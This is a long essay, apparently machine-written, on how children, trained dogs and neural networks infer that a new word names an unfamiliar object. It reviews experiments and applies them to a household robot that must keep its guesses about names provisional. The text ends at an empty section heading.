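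Diesendruck and Markson showed 32 three-year-olds pairs of odd household objects, such as a dumpling press and a Popsicle holder. Half of the children heard a name for one object ("it's a zev") and were then asked to give a puppet "the jop". They chose the unnamed object 82% of the time. The rest heard a fact about one object, such as "my sister gave this to me", and were then asked for "the one my dog likes to play with". They chose the other object 73% of the time, and the difference between the groups could have been chance. A rule about names cannot explain the second group's choices, since a sister's present can also be a dog's favourite toy.

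Children might still have a broader habit of attaching only one piece of information to each object. To test this, Diesendruck and Markson had the experimenter name an object while the puppet was in his house, out of earshot. The puppet then came out and asked for something by a new name. If the children were taking the puppet's ignorance into account, they should have guessed, but they chose the unnamed object 78% of the time.

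This result may not count against the pragmatic account, because ten of the 16 children said the puppet knew the names and only three said he did not. Diesendruck and Markson suggest that the children were following Clark's principle of conventionality and assumed that anyone who speaks English knows what a zev is.

People don't expect a stranger to know who gave the experimenter a toy, so Diesendruck and Markson repeated the test with facts. When the puppet had been out of earshot, the children chose between the objects at random. When he had listened and repeated the fact, they chose the other object 65% of the time. If the children had simply assumed that each object has only one fact, they would have made the same choices in both groups. The evidence is fairly weak, because each group had only 16 children and the groups did not clearly differ on the first trial. Diesendruck and Markson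 also concede that children may follow a naming rule for names and reason about the speaker only for facts.

Adults distinguish names from facts more sharply than three-year-olds do. In a later experiment with 41 adults, participants found the intended object when the speaker used two names, but not when she used two facts. Their explanations also varied depending on whether they had heard names or facts. So the broad tendency in three-year-olds may narrow to word learning as people gain experience with language. This need not count against the pragmatic account. An adult knows that a speaker could mention dozens of facts about the same toy and has no usual one to mention, so a second fact is poor evidence that she means a different toy. In the worked example, this means *f* is high for facts and low for names.

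### What the speaker has already seen

Listeners can use common ground to identify a referent even when nothing in view has a name. In *Pragmatics aid referent disambiguation and word learning in young children and adults*, Bleijlevens, Contier and Behne (2023) tested 72 two- and three-year-olds and 112 adults with a cartoon bear and two unnamed objects. In one version, the bear noticed the first object on a table, said "Aha, look at that", and remarked that the other table was empty. While the bear was away, a second object dropped onto the empty table. The bear returned and said excitedly, "Oh cool! There is a modi on the table!"

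Both children and adults usually chose the second object. The bear had already seen the first one without naming it or getting excited, so "modi" probably referred to the object that was new to the bear. When both objects had arrived while the bear was away, children chose at random, as they did in Bleijlevens and Behne's test of novelty, but adults chose the first object more often than chance.

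Participants also seemed to notice when they lacked evidence. Children looked to their parents on 25% of trials when the bear's history didn't help, compared with 7% when it did. Adults took 3.3 seconds to choose without that help and 1.9 seconds with it. A naming rule can't distinguish between the objects here, so it can't be the only way children work out what a new word refers to. But the experiment doesn't show what children do when one of the objects is familiar, such as a car.

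Bleijlevens and colleagues compared monolingual and bilingual three-year-olds on exclusion and on a common-ground task, and the two groups did equally well on both. If exclusion depends on pragmatic skill, a group that is better at using common ground should have no trouble with exclusion. The result therefore fits the pragmatic account, but it doesn't rule out a separate naming rule.

Children's speech counts against the strictest version of that rule. *By any other name* (2001) reports that 40 three- and four-year-olds, who were taught new words for objects they could already name, produced more than two words per object. In another of its experiments, the number of words that children used for a thing was unrelated to their tendency to give new words to unfamiliar objects. Defenders of the rule can reply that it covers only everyday category names, so a child can call her pet "dog", "animal"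 and "Rex" without breaking it.

Another objection is that three-year-olds are too young for this kind of reasoning. Goodman and Frank cite an experiment in which most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all of the horses had jumped. But three-year-olds do better in games like the one with the faces, where the alternatives are simple objects they can see. Perhaps the five-year-olds could do the reasoning but did not think of "all" as something the speaker could have said. This would also help explain why children who cannot produce the word "corkscrew" fail to rule out the corkscrew, since they can hardly expect the speaker to use a word they can't come up with themselves.

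Communication affects how infants interpret new words, but they may not be reasoning about the speaker's choice of words. In *Twelve-month-olds disambiguate new words using mutual-exclusivity inferences*, Pomiechowska, Bródy and colleagues (2021) showed 12-month-olds a familiar object, such as a ball, beside an unfamiliar one. The infants matched a new word to the unfamiliar object only if someone had first pointed at the familiar one. They failed if the familiar object had moved up and down instead, or if nothing had drawn attention to it. The pattern held in two laboratories and two languages, with 20 infants in each experiment.

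The gesture directed the infants to the wrong object, so they weren't simply following it. Pomiechowska and colleagues argue that infants do not automatically think of a ball they see as a member of the kind "ball", but that pointing prompts them to. This gives them access to its name, which they can use to rule the ball out. On this explanation, pointing helps with one premise of exclusion, that the listener knows what the familiar things are called. The infants would not have to consider what else the speaker could have said.

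These experiments favour the view that children over two can reason about the speaker and do so when the situation requires it. They don't show that children need this reasoning to find a dax beside a cup. Children assume that everyone knows ordinary names, so they will usually expect the speaker to say "cup" if she wants the cup, and a naming rule gives the same answer with less reasoning. A robot has reason to use both, because it can take a prior from the naming rule and use its knowledge of the speaker to decide when to depart from that prior.

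### Speakers who get words wrong

A listener who reasons about the speaker should also consider whether she usually gets words right. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (2026) summarises several experiments. In a 2010 experiment by Diesendruck and others, children were less likely to match a new word to an unfamiliar object if the speaker had used language inaccurately. A fixed naming rule would not explain this. In a 2008 experiment by Birch and others, an accurate speaker and an inaccurate one each called a different object a "ferber". When three-year-olds then had to find the "cheena", they tended to rule out only the accurate speaker's ferber.

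An unreliable speaker can also make children keep to the names they know. Krogh-Jespersen and Echols (2012) found that two-year-olds more readily accepted a second name for a familiar object from an accurate speaker than from an ignorant or inaccurate one. The speaker had already shown which object she meant, so the children had to decide whether to believe her, whereas in Diesendruck's experiment they had to work out what she wanted. Distrust can therefore weaken exclusion when exclusion depends on the speaker's choice of words, but make listeners more likely to keep to familiar names when the speaker openly contradicts them.

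The new experiment in *The role of speaker accuracy* found no statistically significant effect of a speaker's accuracy on how well children remembered new words. Twenty-four children aged four to seven watched one speaker name familiar things correctly and another name them wrongly, for example by calling a house a "dog". Both speakers then taught new words while the object they were naming bounced on the screen. Less than a minute after the lesson, the children picked the right novel object for 61% of the accurate speaker's words and 71% of the inaccurate speaker's.

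When the speakers used new words for familiar things like a cake, the children did no better than chance with either speaker. All 24 could say which speaker was accurate. But the bouncing had already made the referent clear, so the children had nothing to infer from the speaker's choice of words. The study is also too small to rule out a modest effect. It gives a robot little reason to ignore a person's record of accuracy when the referent is still in doubt.

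### Where the argument breaks down

The pragmatic argument fails most simply when the speaker has a different vocabulary. The family that calls the cup by its brand name, for example, would never have said "cup". Children allow for this when speakers use different languages. Diesendruck and Markson describe an experiment by Au and Glusman in which children learned an "English" name for one object, and a second experimenter then asked for something by a "Spanish" name. Both monolingual and bilingual children chose at random.

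A robot that has just met someone may not know how she chooses her words. Suppose it considers a person who knows both words for the cup equally likely to favour "cup" ten to one or to always say "dax". The average of 1/11 and 1 is 6/11, and using this for *f* lowers the utensil's probability from 92% to 65%. Hearing her say "cup" once would rule out the second possibility and restore the 92%. Ordinary conversation can therefore be useful evidence for interpreting later requests, even when it has nothing to do with daxes.

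The argument also holds only if the person knows which words the robot knows. Suppose the manual for her previous robot called cups "daxes". She may then call a cup a "dax" because she wants to be understood, and a robot that reasons about her as a cooperative speaker will wrongly bring the utensil. Both are cooperating, but they are mistaken about their common ground. Software agents have the same problem when a user picks up a tool's nickname from colleagues and assumes the agent has heard it too. People can roughly guess a child's vocabulary from her age, but they have no similar way to guess a machine's.

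Even when speakers know what the listener knows, they don't always act on it. Goodman and Frank acknowledge a large body of evidence that speakers are egocentric and prone to error, and that people choose their words under time pressure. They present the model mainly as a description of what listeners assume, perhaps too optimistically, about speakers. In a kitchen, the person may have called the cup a "dax" because they had just seen the word on a label and it was the first that came to mind.

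She may also misspeak. A slip is equally likely whichever object she wants, so it leaves the robot with the even odds it had before she spoke. If there is a 20% chance that "dax" was a slip, the probability that she means the utensil is 0.8 × 11/12 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 83%. If she has been mixing up words all morning and the chance of a slip is 60%, that probability falls to about 67%, the same as for a speaker who uses both words for the cup equally often.

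## Finding the right object versus learning the word

If the robot brings the utensil and the person takes it without comment, the robot might save "dax" as the utensil's name. But choosing correctly by exclusion is poor evidence that the robot has learned the word, because it would have brought the same utensil if the person had said "zot" or "modi".

Experiments with dogs provide a clear example of how easily researchers can mistake a correct choice for a learned word.

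### Dogs that know their toys by name

Rico was a border collie whose owners reported that he knew the names of over 200 items, mostly children's toys and balls. In *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) tested this by laying out ten items at a time in one room while Rico waited with his owner in another. He brought the right item on 37 of 40 requests. Nobody could see him while he searched, so nobody could give him clues.

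The researchers then put a new item among seven familiar ones, and the owner asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new item in seven of ten sessions. To test his memory four weeks later, they placed each item he had fetched correctly among four familiar items and four completely new ones, and he brought it in three of six sessions. When they repeated the procedure with other items and waited only ten minutes, he succeeded in four of six. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that Rico could learn a name from a single exposure, and compared his four-week score with that of three-year-old children.

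The four-week result could easily be luck. A dog that ruled out the familiar items and picked one of the other five at random would get at least three out of six about 10% of the time. The chance of matching or beating the ten-minute result this way is about 2%.

*Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier* (Griebel and Oller, 2012) raised a more serious objection. After Rico ruled out the familiar items, five were left, and he had fetched only one of them before. He could have chosen it because he remembered fetching it, or getting a reward for it, without remembering its name. Griebel and Oller call this "extended exclusion".

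The same objection applies to Chaser, a border collie who learned more than 1,000 names over three years of training for four to five hours a day. She and Rico took the same kind of memory test for new names, and it could not show whether they had learned them. But exclusion can't explain how either dog chose among toys that all had familiar names. Chaser could also pick up a toy, touch it with her nose or put a paw on it, depending on the command, so she had learned more than fixed "fetch" commands.

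Griebel and Oller tried a stricter test with Bailey, a 12-year-old Yorkshire terrier with 117 named toys. At first, she brought only two of ten new toys by exclusion, and she often barked or refused to go. Her owner then played with her using two new toys, Triceratops and Dora the Explorer, and said their names during play. After that, Bailey picked out the requested new toy from among familiar ones on 8 of 11 trials, and she succeeded on 6 of 10 trials of a memory test like Rico's.

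Finally, the researchers put only Triceratops and Dora in front of the fireplace, and the owner asked for one of them. Bailey was right on 16 of 40 trials, when about 20 would be expected by chance. She had passed the earlier tests without knowing which name went with which toy. By the time she could reliably tell the names apart, she had practised fetching the two toys more than 150 times over more than a month. Griebel and Oller acknowledge that her failure doesn't prove Rico had failed to learn the names, and she may have been slow because of her age.

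*Rapid learning of object names in dogs* (Fugazza, Andics and colleagues, 2021) used the two-toy test to compare two ways of introducing a name. The main subjects were Whisky, a border collie, and Vicky Nina, a Yorkshire terrier, who already knew dozens of names. In one condition, the owner played with the dog and a new toy and said the toy's name four times. In the other, the new toy lay among seven familiar ones and the owner asked for it by name four times. After meeting two new toys in the same way, the dog had a two-minute break and then had to choose between them.

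| Dog | Correct choices after play | Correct choices after exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Whisky | 17 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Vicky Nina | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Both dogs did better than chance after play, but not after exclusion. Whisky had brought the new toy all 40 times during the exclusion task, but still could not tell the two toys apart by name afterwards. Fugazza and colleagues avoid comparing the two conditions directly because play was also quicker and more familiar, with no other toys to distract the dog. Even the two-toy test is slightly lenient, because a dog that remembers one name can use exclusion to find the other toy.

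Names from such brief play did not last. After ten minutes, the two dogs were right on only 20 of 36 trials, which could have been chance. Dogs remember names for much longer after more practice. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2021), the owners of six dogs with large vocabularies had a week to teach 12 names through play, and each dog learned 11 or 12 of them. The owners put the toys away after another week of play. Two months later, the dogs brought the right toy 57% of the time, compared with at most 25% for a dog guessing among the new toys. In *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024), five such dogs still remembered between three and nine of 12 names after two years.

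These dogs can also learn names by overhearing people, according to a January 2026 study by Dror and others in *Science*. *How dogs learn by overhearing*, a summary from the University of Veterinary Medicine, Vienna, describes tests of ten dogs. In one condition, owners named two new toys while playing with the dog. In the other, they talked about new toys with another person while the dog listened. The dogs heard about each toy for eight minutes in total, and seven learned the names in both conditions. On the first test trials, they chose correctly 80% of the time after play and 100% of the time after overhearing. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Dogs Are ‘Gifted Word Learners’ That Learn Language by Eavesdropping* gives scores of 90% after play and 80% after overhearing, and reports that the difference was statistically negligible.

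In this test, the two new toys lay among nine familiar ones. A dog that only ruled out the familiar toys would have been right about half the time, so extended exclusion doesn't explain the scores. In a second experiment, owners showed the dog a toy, put it out of sight in a bucket and only then named it, and most of the dogs still learned the name. In all of these situations, people made it clear which toy they meant, so the dogs didn't have to work it out by exclusion.

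Very few dogs can do any of this. *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2023) found only 41 of these "gifted word learners" in a five-year search, just over half of them border collies. About three-quarters of the owners who answered a questionnaire had not set out to teach their dogs names. When Fugazza and colleagues gave 20 ordinary family dogs the same brief play sessions as Whisky and Vicky Nina, the dogs chose correctly 49.8% of the time. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog* notes that other dogs have failed to learn object names even after months of intensive training.

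### What children remember

Children also forget most names they have worked out by exclusion. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, asked two-year-olds to pick familiar and novel objects by name and tested their memory five minutes later. Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, report that the children chose the right object for 73% of the familiar names and 69% of the new ones. In the memory test, the children saw two objects they had matched to new names and a third they had seen but not heard named, and they did no better than chance.

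The children did remember the first four new names of the session if, after they chose an object, the experimenter lifted it up, pointed to it and named it while they were looking. Saying the name while a child happened to be looking at the object was not enough for them to remember it.

*The right thing at the right time* (Axelsson, Churchley and Horst, 2012) proposed that the help works by directing the child's attention. A child choosing by exclusion has to look at the familiar objects to rule them out, but to remember the new object, she has to look at that one instead. The researchers tested this with 48 two-year-olds in four groups. After each choice, the experimenter named the right object for every child. She also flashed a light beneath it for one group, put transparent covers over the other objects for another, did both for a third, and just pointed at the right object for the last.

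Five minutes later, the children who had seen the light remembered 60% of the names they had matched correctly, and the other children remembered 40%. Guessing would have given 33%. The group that had only seen her point did no better than chance. Each group had 12 children, and a comparison of all four groups was not statistically significant, so this is modest evidence for the explanation.

Knowing the object beforehand may also help. When Kucker and Samuelson let two-year-olds briefly explore the novel objects before the task, 10 of the 13 who then chose correctly also remembered the right object five minutes later, compared with 6 of 18 who had heard the new words in advance and 8 of 18 who had no preparation. However, each child in these experiments had just one new name to learn, so the children could have succeeded by remembering which object the experimenter had asked for, even if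 they had forgotten what she called it.

Studies of older children often find better memory, but many of the tests have the same weakness. In a 1997 experiment by Markson and Bloom, three- and four-year-olds could pick out a named object a month later. It was the only object with a new name, so Axelsson and colleagues suggest that the children may just have remembered that it was special. *Remembering New Words* reports that in Carey and Bartlett's experiment with the word "chromium", 8 of 19 three-year-olds showed they understood the word after 7 to 10 days, when choosing among nine objects. But the teacher had explicitly contrasted the word with "red".

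In a larger study, Vlach and Sandhofer (2012) tested 216 children on new words immediately, after a week or after a month. The children forgot the words quickly, at a rate typical of memory in general. *Mine, Mine, Mine* reports that three-year-olds could remember words for up to a week when the researchers repeated the name or made the object more noticeable.

Bredemann and Vlach (2021), in *Where's the Advantage?*, compared immediate choices with memory in 39 children whose average age was just under four. When shown a familiar object and a novel one, the children chose the novel object for 79% of 40 new words. Five minutes later, they picked the right object 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Adults, also given 40 words, fell from 86% to 59%. A separate group of children given only four words scored 97% at first and 78% five minutes later.

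But the memory test, much like Rico's, placed the right object beside a familiar object and one the child had never seen. A child could get every answer right by choosing the unfamiliar object she had seen earlier. The 46% and 78% are therefore upper limits on how many names the children remembered.

The same weakness makes another of Bredemann and Vlach's results hard to interpret. In the first experiment, they gave each novel object a second new name immediately after the first. The object now had a name too, so exclusion no longer singled it out, and the children chose it only 58% of the time. Yet five minutes later the children did about as well with the second names (43%) as with the first (46%). Bredemann and Vlach conclude that exclusion helps children choose but doesn't help them remember. However, the children may have recognized the object and ignored the name, which would also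 produce similar scores for both names.

### How to test whether someone has learned the word

To separate learning a word from finding its referent, a test should use at least two new names and offer only objects that the learner has heard named and has seen about equally often. The table gives the score a learner could reach by remembering which objects she had seen and which had names, but not which name belonged to which object.

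| Experiment | Objects in the memory test | Possible score without learning the names |
|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues | The right toy, four familiar toys, four brand-new toys | 100% |
| Bredemann and Vlach | The right object, one familiar object, one brand-new object | 100% |
| Kucker and Samuelson | The only object with a new name, two others seen earlier | 100% |
| Horst and Samuelson | Two objects with new names, one seen earlier without a name | 50% |
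| Griebel and Oller | Two toys with new names | 50% |
| Axelsson and colleagues | Three objects with new names | 33% |

The test in Horst and Samuelson's experiment was lenient, since the two-year-olds could have scored 50% just by remembering which objects had names. This would be a problem if they had passed, but they scored below 50%.

An engineer testing whether a robot has learned "dax" needs the same control. She should teach the robot a second new word for another gadget, then offer it both gadgets together.

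### Keeping a guess provisional

A robot can save a picture of the utensil with the word "dax" and retrieve both a year later, so it doesn't have a toddler's trouble remembering. But it will remember a wrong guess just as well. A two-year-old who wrongly takes "dax" to mean the utensil may forget the connection before it misleads her, while a robot may keep using it indefinitely.

Suppose a metal gadget and a plastic gadget lie beside the cup, and the robot has no name for either. The person asks for "the dax", meaning the plastic one. With the same doubts as before, each gadget has a 42.5% chance of being the dax, and there is a 15% chance that the dax is neither. The robot happens to bring the metal one. The person is on the phone, so she says nothing and fetches the plastic one herself later. The robot saves "dax" as the name of the metal gadget.

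The next morning, both gadgets are on the counter again and she asks for "the zot", which is the metal one. The robot reasons that the metal gadget already has a name, so the zot must be the plastic one. It brings the wrong gadget and saves a second wrong name. If a third gadget appears and she asks for "the wug", the robot will rule out the first two and bring the right one. Its vocabulary will then look correct, although two of the three names are wrong.

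A robot that had kept its first guess provisional would have been much less confident about the zot. Suppose it assumes that the zot is one of the two gadgets and that neither gadget has two names. There are three possibilities:

- If "dax" means the metal gadget (42.5%), the zot is the plastic one.
- If "dax" means the plastic gadget (42.5%), the zot is the metal one.
- If "dax" means neither (15%), the zot is equally likely to be either.

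The plastic gadget's chance of being the zot is therefore 0.425 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 50%. The robot that saved its guess as a fact would put it at 100%. Both robots use exclusion, but only one accounts for having guessed the first name.

The person's silence after the first delivery is some evidence that the robot guessed right, and it is stronger evidence if she rarely lets mistakes pass. If she never objects when the robot is right and objects half the time when it is wrong, her silence raises the chance that "dax" means the metal gadget from 42.5% to about 60%. The chance that the plastic gadget is the zot then rises to about 65%. "Thanks, that's the dax" would be far better evidence, because it names the object explicitly, as the experimenter did for the two-year-olds and the owners did during play. The robot can also ask her for confirmation, though that would interrupt her.

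If the robot brings the metal gadget every time it hears "dax", it should not count each delivery as a success, because it would grow more confident without learning anything from the person. Later scenes can provide evidence if the robot has kept both gadgets as possible meanings. For example, if she asks for the dax when only the plastic gadget is on the counter, it is more likely that "dax" means that gadget. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* describes a similar theory of human learning, in which people gather evidence over many occasions and weaken wrong connections as well as strengthening right ones. Researchers still dispute whether people learn words this way.

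For each guess, the robot should save the word, the object it chose, the other candidates and its reason for choosing. It should also record which later guesses depended on this one. Suppose it brings the plastic gadget as the "zot", and the person says, "No, that's the dax." The robot can then correct "dax" and find that it had ruled out the metal gadget only because it had mistaken that gadget for the dax, so the metal gadget is probably the zot. Without this record, it might correct one name and leave the other wrong.

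Software agents that keep written notes between sessions need to be just as careful. An agent that guesses that "dax" means the third tool might write "dax = third tool" in its notes. A week later, it may read this as something the user told it, and so rule out the third tool when the user mentions another unfamiliar name. A better note would be "User asked for 'dax'; I assumed the third tool because the other two had names; not confirmed."

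## Whether neural networks infer by exclusion

An agent's explanation that it chose the third tool "because the other two had names" is accurate only if it reasoned that way. Most current agents run on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers called weights. Engineers don't usually write an exclusion rule into these networks, so whether a network chooses the unnamed utensil in response to "dax" depends mostly on its training.

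### How training can teach the opposite

Suppose a network has one output for each thing on the counter: the cup, the spoon and the unnamed utensil. It gives each output a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Each training example raises the right answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer, and lowers every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's own probability. No training example names the utensil, so it is never the right answer and its score only goes down.

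One part of each score depends on the word, and another part is the same for every word. Suppose the shared parts start equal, so each object has a probability of 1/3. An example with "cup" raises the cup's score by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3 each, and an example with "spoon" does the same for the spoon. Together, the two examples raise the cup and the spoon by 1/3 each and lower the utensil by 2/3. The utensil's probability is now about 16%, and further examples will reduce it more. When the network first receives "dax", it has had no training on that word, but its training on the other words has already lowered the utensil's score.

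In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, Gandhi and Lake (2019) showed how general this problem is. They paired 100 made-up words one to one with 100 made-up objects, trained networks on 90 of the pairs, and then presented the other ten words. The training did not reveal which of the ten unused objects each new word meant, but a network that had learned the one-to-one pattern would have given those ten objects a combined probability of 1. A network that assigned equal probability to all 100 objects would have given them 0.1.

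None of the more than 400 networks tested came close to 1. In almost all of them, the probability of the unused objects fell towards zero as the network got better at the words it was learning. Penalizing the networks for overconfidence kept this probability at its starting level but lowered their confidence on the familiar words. Adding thousands of one-to-one pairs didn't help either.

Gandhi and Lake found a similar mismatch with photographs. They trained a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, and showed it some categories much more often than others. After about 9,000 pictures, it gave all the categories it had not yet seen a combined chance of less than 5%. New categories kept appearing more than 5% of the time until it had seen at least 111,000 pictures.

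These networks had a fixed list of possible answers and no signal that a word was new. Gandhi and Lake acknowledge that a network can learn to infer by exclusion if it is trained on exclusion problems. They wanted to know whether the ability would arise from ordinary training, as it seems to in children.

### Making words compete

A network can infer by exclusion much better if its training or its method of choosing makes words compete for objects. *Deep daxes* (Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda, 2020) tested both options with networks that measure how similar a word is to an object. Training increased the similarity of words and objects that occurred together and reduced it for random mismatches. Words competed for an object when the mismatches paired it with wrong words, while pairing a word with wrong objects made the objects compete for the word.

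At test time, the network could choose the object most similar to "dax", or it could compare how well "dax" fits each object with how well all the other words fit it. Suppose "dax" has a similarity of 0.3 to both the cup and the utensil, while "cup" has a similarity of 0.9 to the cup and 0.1 to the utensil. The first method gives a tie. Under the second, "dax" has 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 25%, of the cup's total similarity and 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 75%, of the utensil's, so the network picks the utensil, in line with the pragmatic argument that a speaker who meant the cup would have said "cup".

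Gulordava and colleagues trained some networks on transcripts of adults talking to young children and others on photographs with captions. Dogs were the novel objects in the photographs because the researchers had removed every example that paired a dog with its name. The table shows how often the networks chose the novel object.

| What competed in training | Transcripts, by similarity | Transcripts, comparing words | Photographs, by similarity | Photographs, comparing words |
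|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and objects | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Objects only | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Words only | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 45% | 45% |

The benefit of comparing words is clearest in the networks trained only with competition between objects. On the transcripts, they scored little better than chance when choosing by similarity but 80% when comparing words, with no further training. The gain was smaller with photographs, where the network also had to tell a dog from everything else in the picture.

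These networks had some help that a child in a laboratory doesn't get. During training, they never saw "dax" matched with the right object, but the novel words and objects could appear among the mismatches. A network might therefore have already done part of the excluding, for example by learning that a book is not called a "dax".

*Reinforcement of Semantic Representations in Pragmatic Agents* (Ohmer, König and Franke, 2020) added pragmatic inference to learning. Its artificial listeners kept a table of how strongly each word went with each object and earned a reward for choosing the correct object. A literal listener looked up only the word it had heard. A pragmatic listener used the Rational Speech Act model to consider which word a speaker would have chosen for each object.

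When a literal listener is rewarded for matching "cup" with the cup, it updates only the entries for "cup" in its table of links between words and objects. A pragmatic listener's choice depends on the whole table, so the same reward also strengthens the links between the other words and the other objects, which teaches it something about "dax" before it hears the word.

Ohmer and colleagues scored how often listeners chose novel objects for novel words, on a scale where 0 means at chance level and 1 means always. The literal listeners scored 0 and the pragmatic ones scored 1. Pairs of literal agents that had to invent a language together scored below 0 because they had never been rewarded for choosing an object that was absent from training. Pairs of pragmatic agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99.

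The researchers then gave the literal listeners' tables to pragmatic listeners, which scored at least 0.99. Literal listeners with pragmatic listeners' tables scored between 0.42 and 0.54. So pragmatic inference worked best when listeners used it to choose, but using it only during training also had an effect. The vocabularies had at most ten words, and the tables already had a place for each novel word and object. A later version, *Mutual Exclusivity in Pragmatic Agents* (2021), extended the method to a deep neural network whose training data did not include the novel test items.

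An engineer could therefore keep a robot's trained recognition network and add the comparison between words when the robot chooses an object. *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (2016) used a similar method in a program that learned commands from its user. After learning "remove red", the program assigned a lower probability to "remove cyan" meaning the same action.

### Speech, pictures and text

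Some networks show the mutual exclusivity effect without reasoning about speakers. In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) trained a network to match spoken words with photographs. Given a novel word and a choice between a familiar and a novel object, the network chose the novel one more often. The effect was stronger in networks that had learned more about images beforehand.

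Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025), in *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, improved the design and tested it in English, French and Dutch. Each model learned the names of 13 kinds of object, such as clocks and umbrellas, and then heard words for 19 other kinds. Models trained in one language chose the novel object 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much better at recognizing familiar objects, which they did at least 98% of the time.

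Bilingual models mostly scored slightly lower, between 63.5% and 66.8%, but the French and Dutch model scored 69.4% on French words, above the French-only model's 67.6%. Most of these differences are about as small as the variation between training runs. In *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (2024), by contrast, an earlier multilingual model showed a stronger effect than the monolingual model. These results are therefore weak evidence about how bilingualism affects children.

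Oneată and colleagues offer a simple explanation of how a network can choose correctly without excluding anything. The model gives each sound and picture a position in a shared space, and training spreads the familiar kinds out into tight, separate clusters. They found that unfamiliar words and unfamiliar pictures tend to land between the clusters, and so end up near each other. Because this model trains only on familiar kinds, it never learns that a particular unfamiliar object is wrong, unlike the network with a fixed list of answers.

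A robot with this kind of network would often bring the unnamed utensil when asked for a dax. But it would do this by matching one unfamiliar thing with another, much as some psychologists have proposed that infants do. It would have trouble telling two unnamed gadgets apart, because novel items of different kinds overlap in the space between the clusters.

The effect did not appear in small models trained on text alone. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 language models on about four million words of adults talking to children. The main test introduced two familiar things, such as a cup and a book, and named one, such as the cup. It then measured how likely the model was to finish "this is a" with "cup". If the models excluded things already named, naming the cup should have made "cup" less likely, but it made the word more likely in 85% to 100% of cases, depending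 on the model's size and training.

The training text explains why. When adults talk to young children, they repeat themselves ("That's a ball. See the ball?"). When one of the nine nouns in the test appeared, it appeared again within three sentences about 36% of the time. Only 0.06% of sentences contained two or more of these nouns. A model that predicts the next word in such text learns to predict repetition.

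Cacioli also tested invented words, and some models' answers seemed to fit inference by exclusion. But the models gave the expected answer most often when the text mentioned no familiar object to exclude. They averaged 6 expected answers out of 8 in that condition and 2.7 out of 8 in the full test. The models were probably responding to similarities in how they represented the invented words.

Cacioli suggests that exclusion may require words to have something to refer to, such as pictures or objects. The comparison with the speech models is indirect, because they also differ from these models in design and training. The main test is also an unusual one for exclusion, since it contains no novel word. "This" and "that" may refer to the same cup, which would make repeating the word reasonable.

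This leaves open what a software agent would do with an unknown tool name. The largest of Cacioli's models had 33.5 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run such agents, and Cacioli does not rule out exclusion at larger scales. The training data of large language models probably includes psychology papers about children and the "dax", so an engineer who wants to test one should make up new words.

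### Finding the dax in a picture

*MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger vision-language models could find a novel object in a realistic scene. The researchers generated pictures of living rooms and bedrooms containing everyday objects, such as a dog or a guitar, and one or two of 64 invented shapes. They designed the shapes to resemble nothing in particular, so a model was unlikely to know a name for them. The model saw a picture with a question such as "Where is the dax?" and had to draw a box around the object or mark its outline. The researchers reassigned the invented words at random for each run.

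There were 100 scenes for each combination of familiar and novel objects, each shown from 25 angles. Thai and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had also found the familiar objects correctly, since a model that doesn't recognize a dog cannot rule it out. They then calculated:

ME score = (*N* − *K*) / (*N* + *K*)

*N* is how often the model matched the novel word to the novel object, and *K* is how often it matched the word to a familiar one. A score of 1 means the model always chose the novel object, and −1 means it always chose a familiar one. The table shows the share of these choices that went to the novel object, calculated as (score + 1) / 2.

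| Model | One familiar object, one novel | Two familiar objects, one novel |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 74% | 53% |
| F-LMM | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | 44% | 16% |
| Random choice among the objects | 50% | 33% |

CogVLM did best, with an ME score of 0.472, which fell to 0.050 when the scene included a second familiar object. Part of this drop reflects a lower chance level, because a random choice among three objects would be right only 33% of the time and score −0.333. CogVLM was still well above that level, while F-LMM was close to it and the other four models were below it.

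But an extra familiar object should hardly affect a listener who excludes familiar objects, just as adding a fork to the counter would not change the robot's chance of choosing the unfamiliar utensil if it knows the word "fork". Thai and colleagues suggest that the extra object made the scenes more cluttered, with objects hiding parts of one another. This could make the novel shape harder to find, but it does not fully explain why models that had found both familiar objects applied the new word to one of them more often.

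When a scene contained two novel objects, exclusion could not identify the dax. Most models chose between the two about equally, as they should have. A description of position, such as "The dog is to the left of the dax", reduced every model's share of wrong choices. CogVLM's share fell from 53% to 38%, and Gemini's from 51% to 26%.

These scores are now history. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

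*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 on a similar kind of exclusion in grammar. English speakers say that a child is "asleep" but avoid "the asleep child". The models followed this pattern with familiar adjectives but not with invented ones of the same type. GPT-5.4 preferred to put these invented adjectives before the noun in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for other invented adjectives. The models may not have recognized which type the invented words belonged to. Still, the result is a reason to test a current model on unfamiliar words before relying on it to treat them like familiar ones.

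### When a model draws no box

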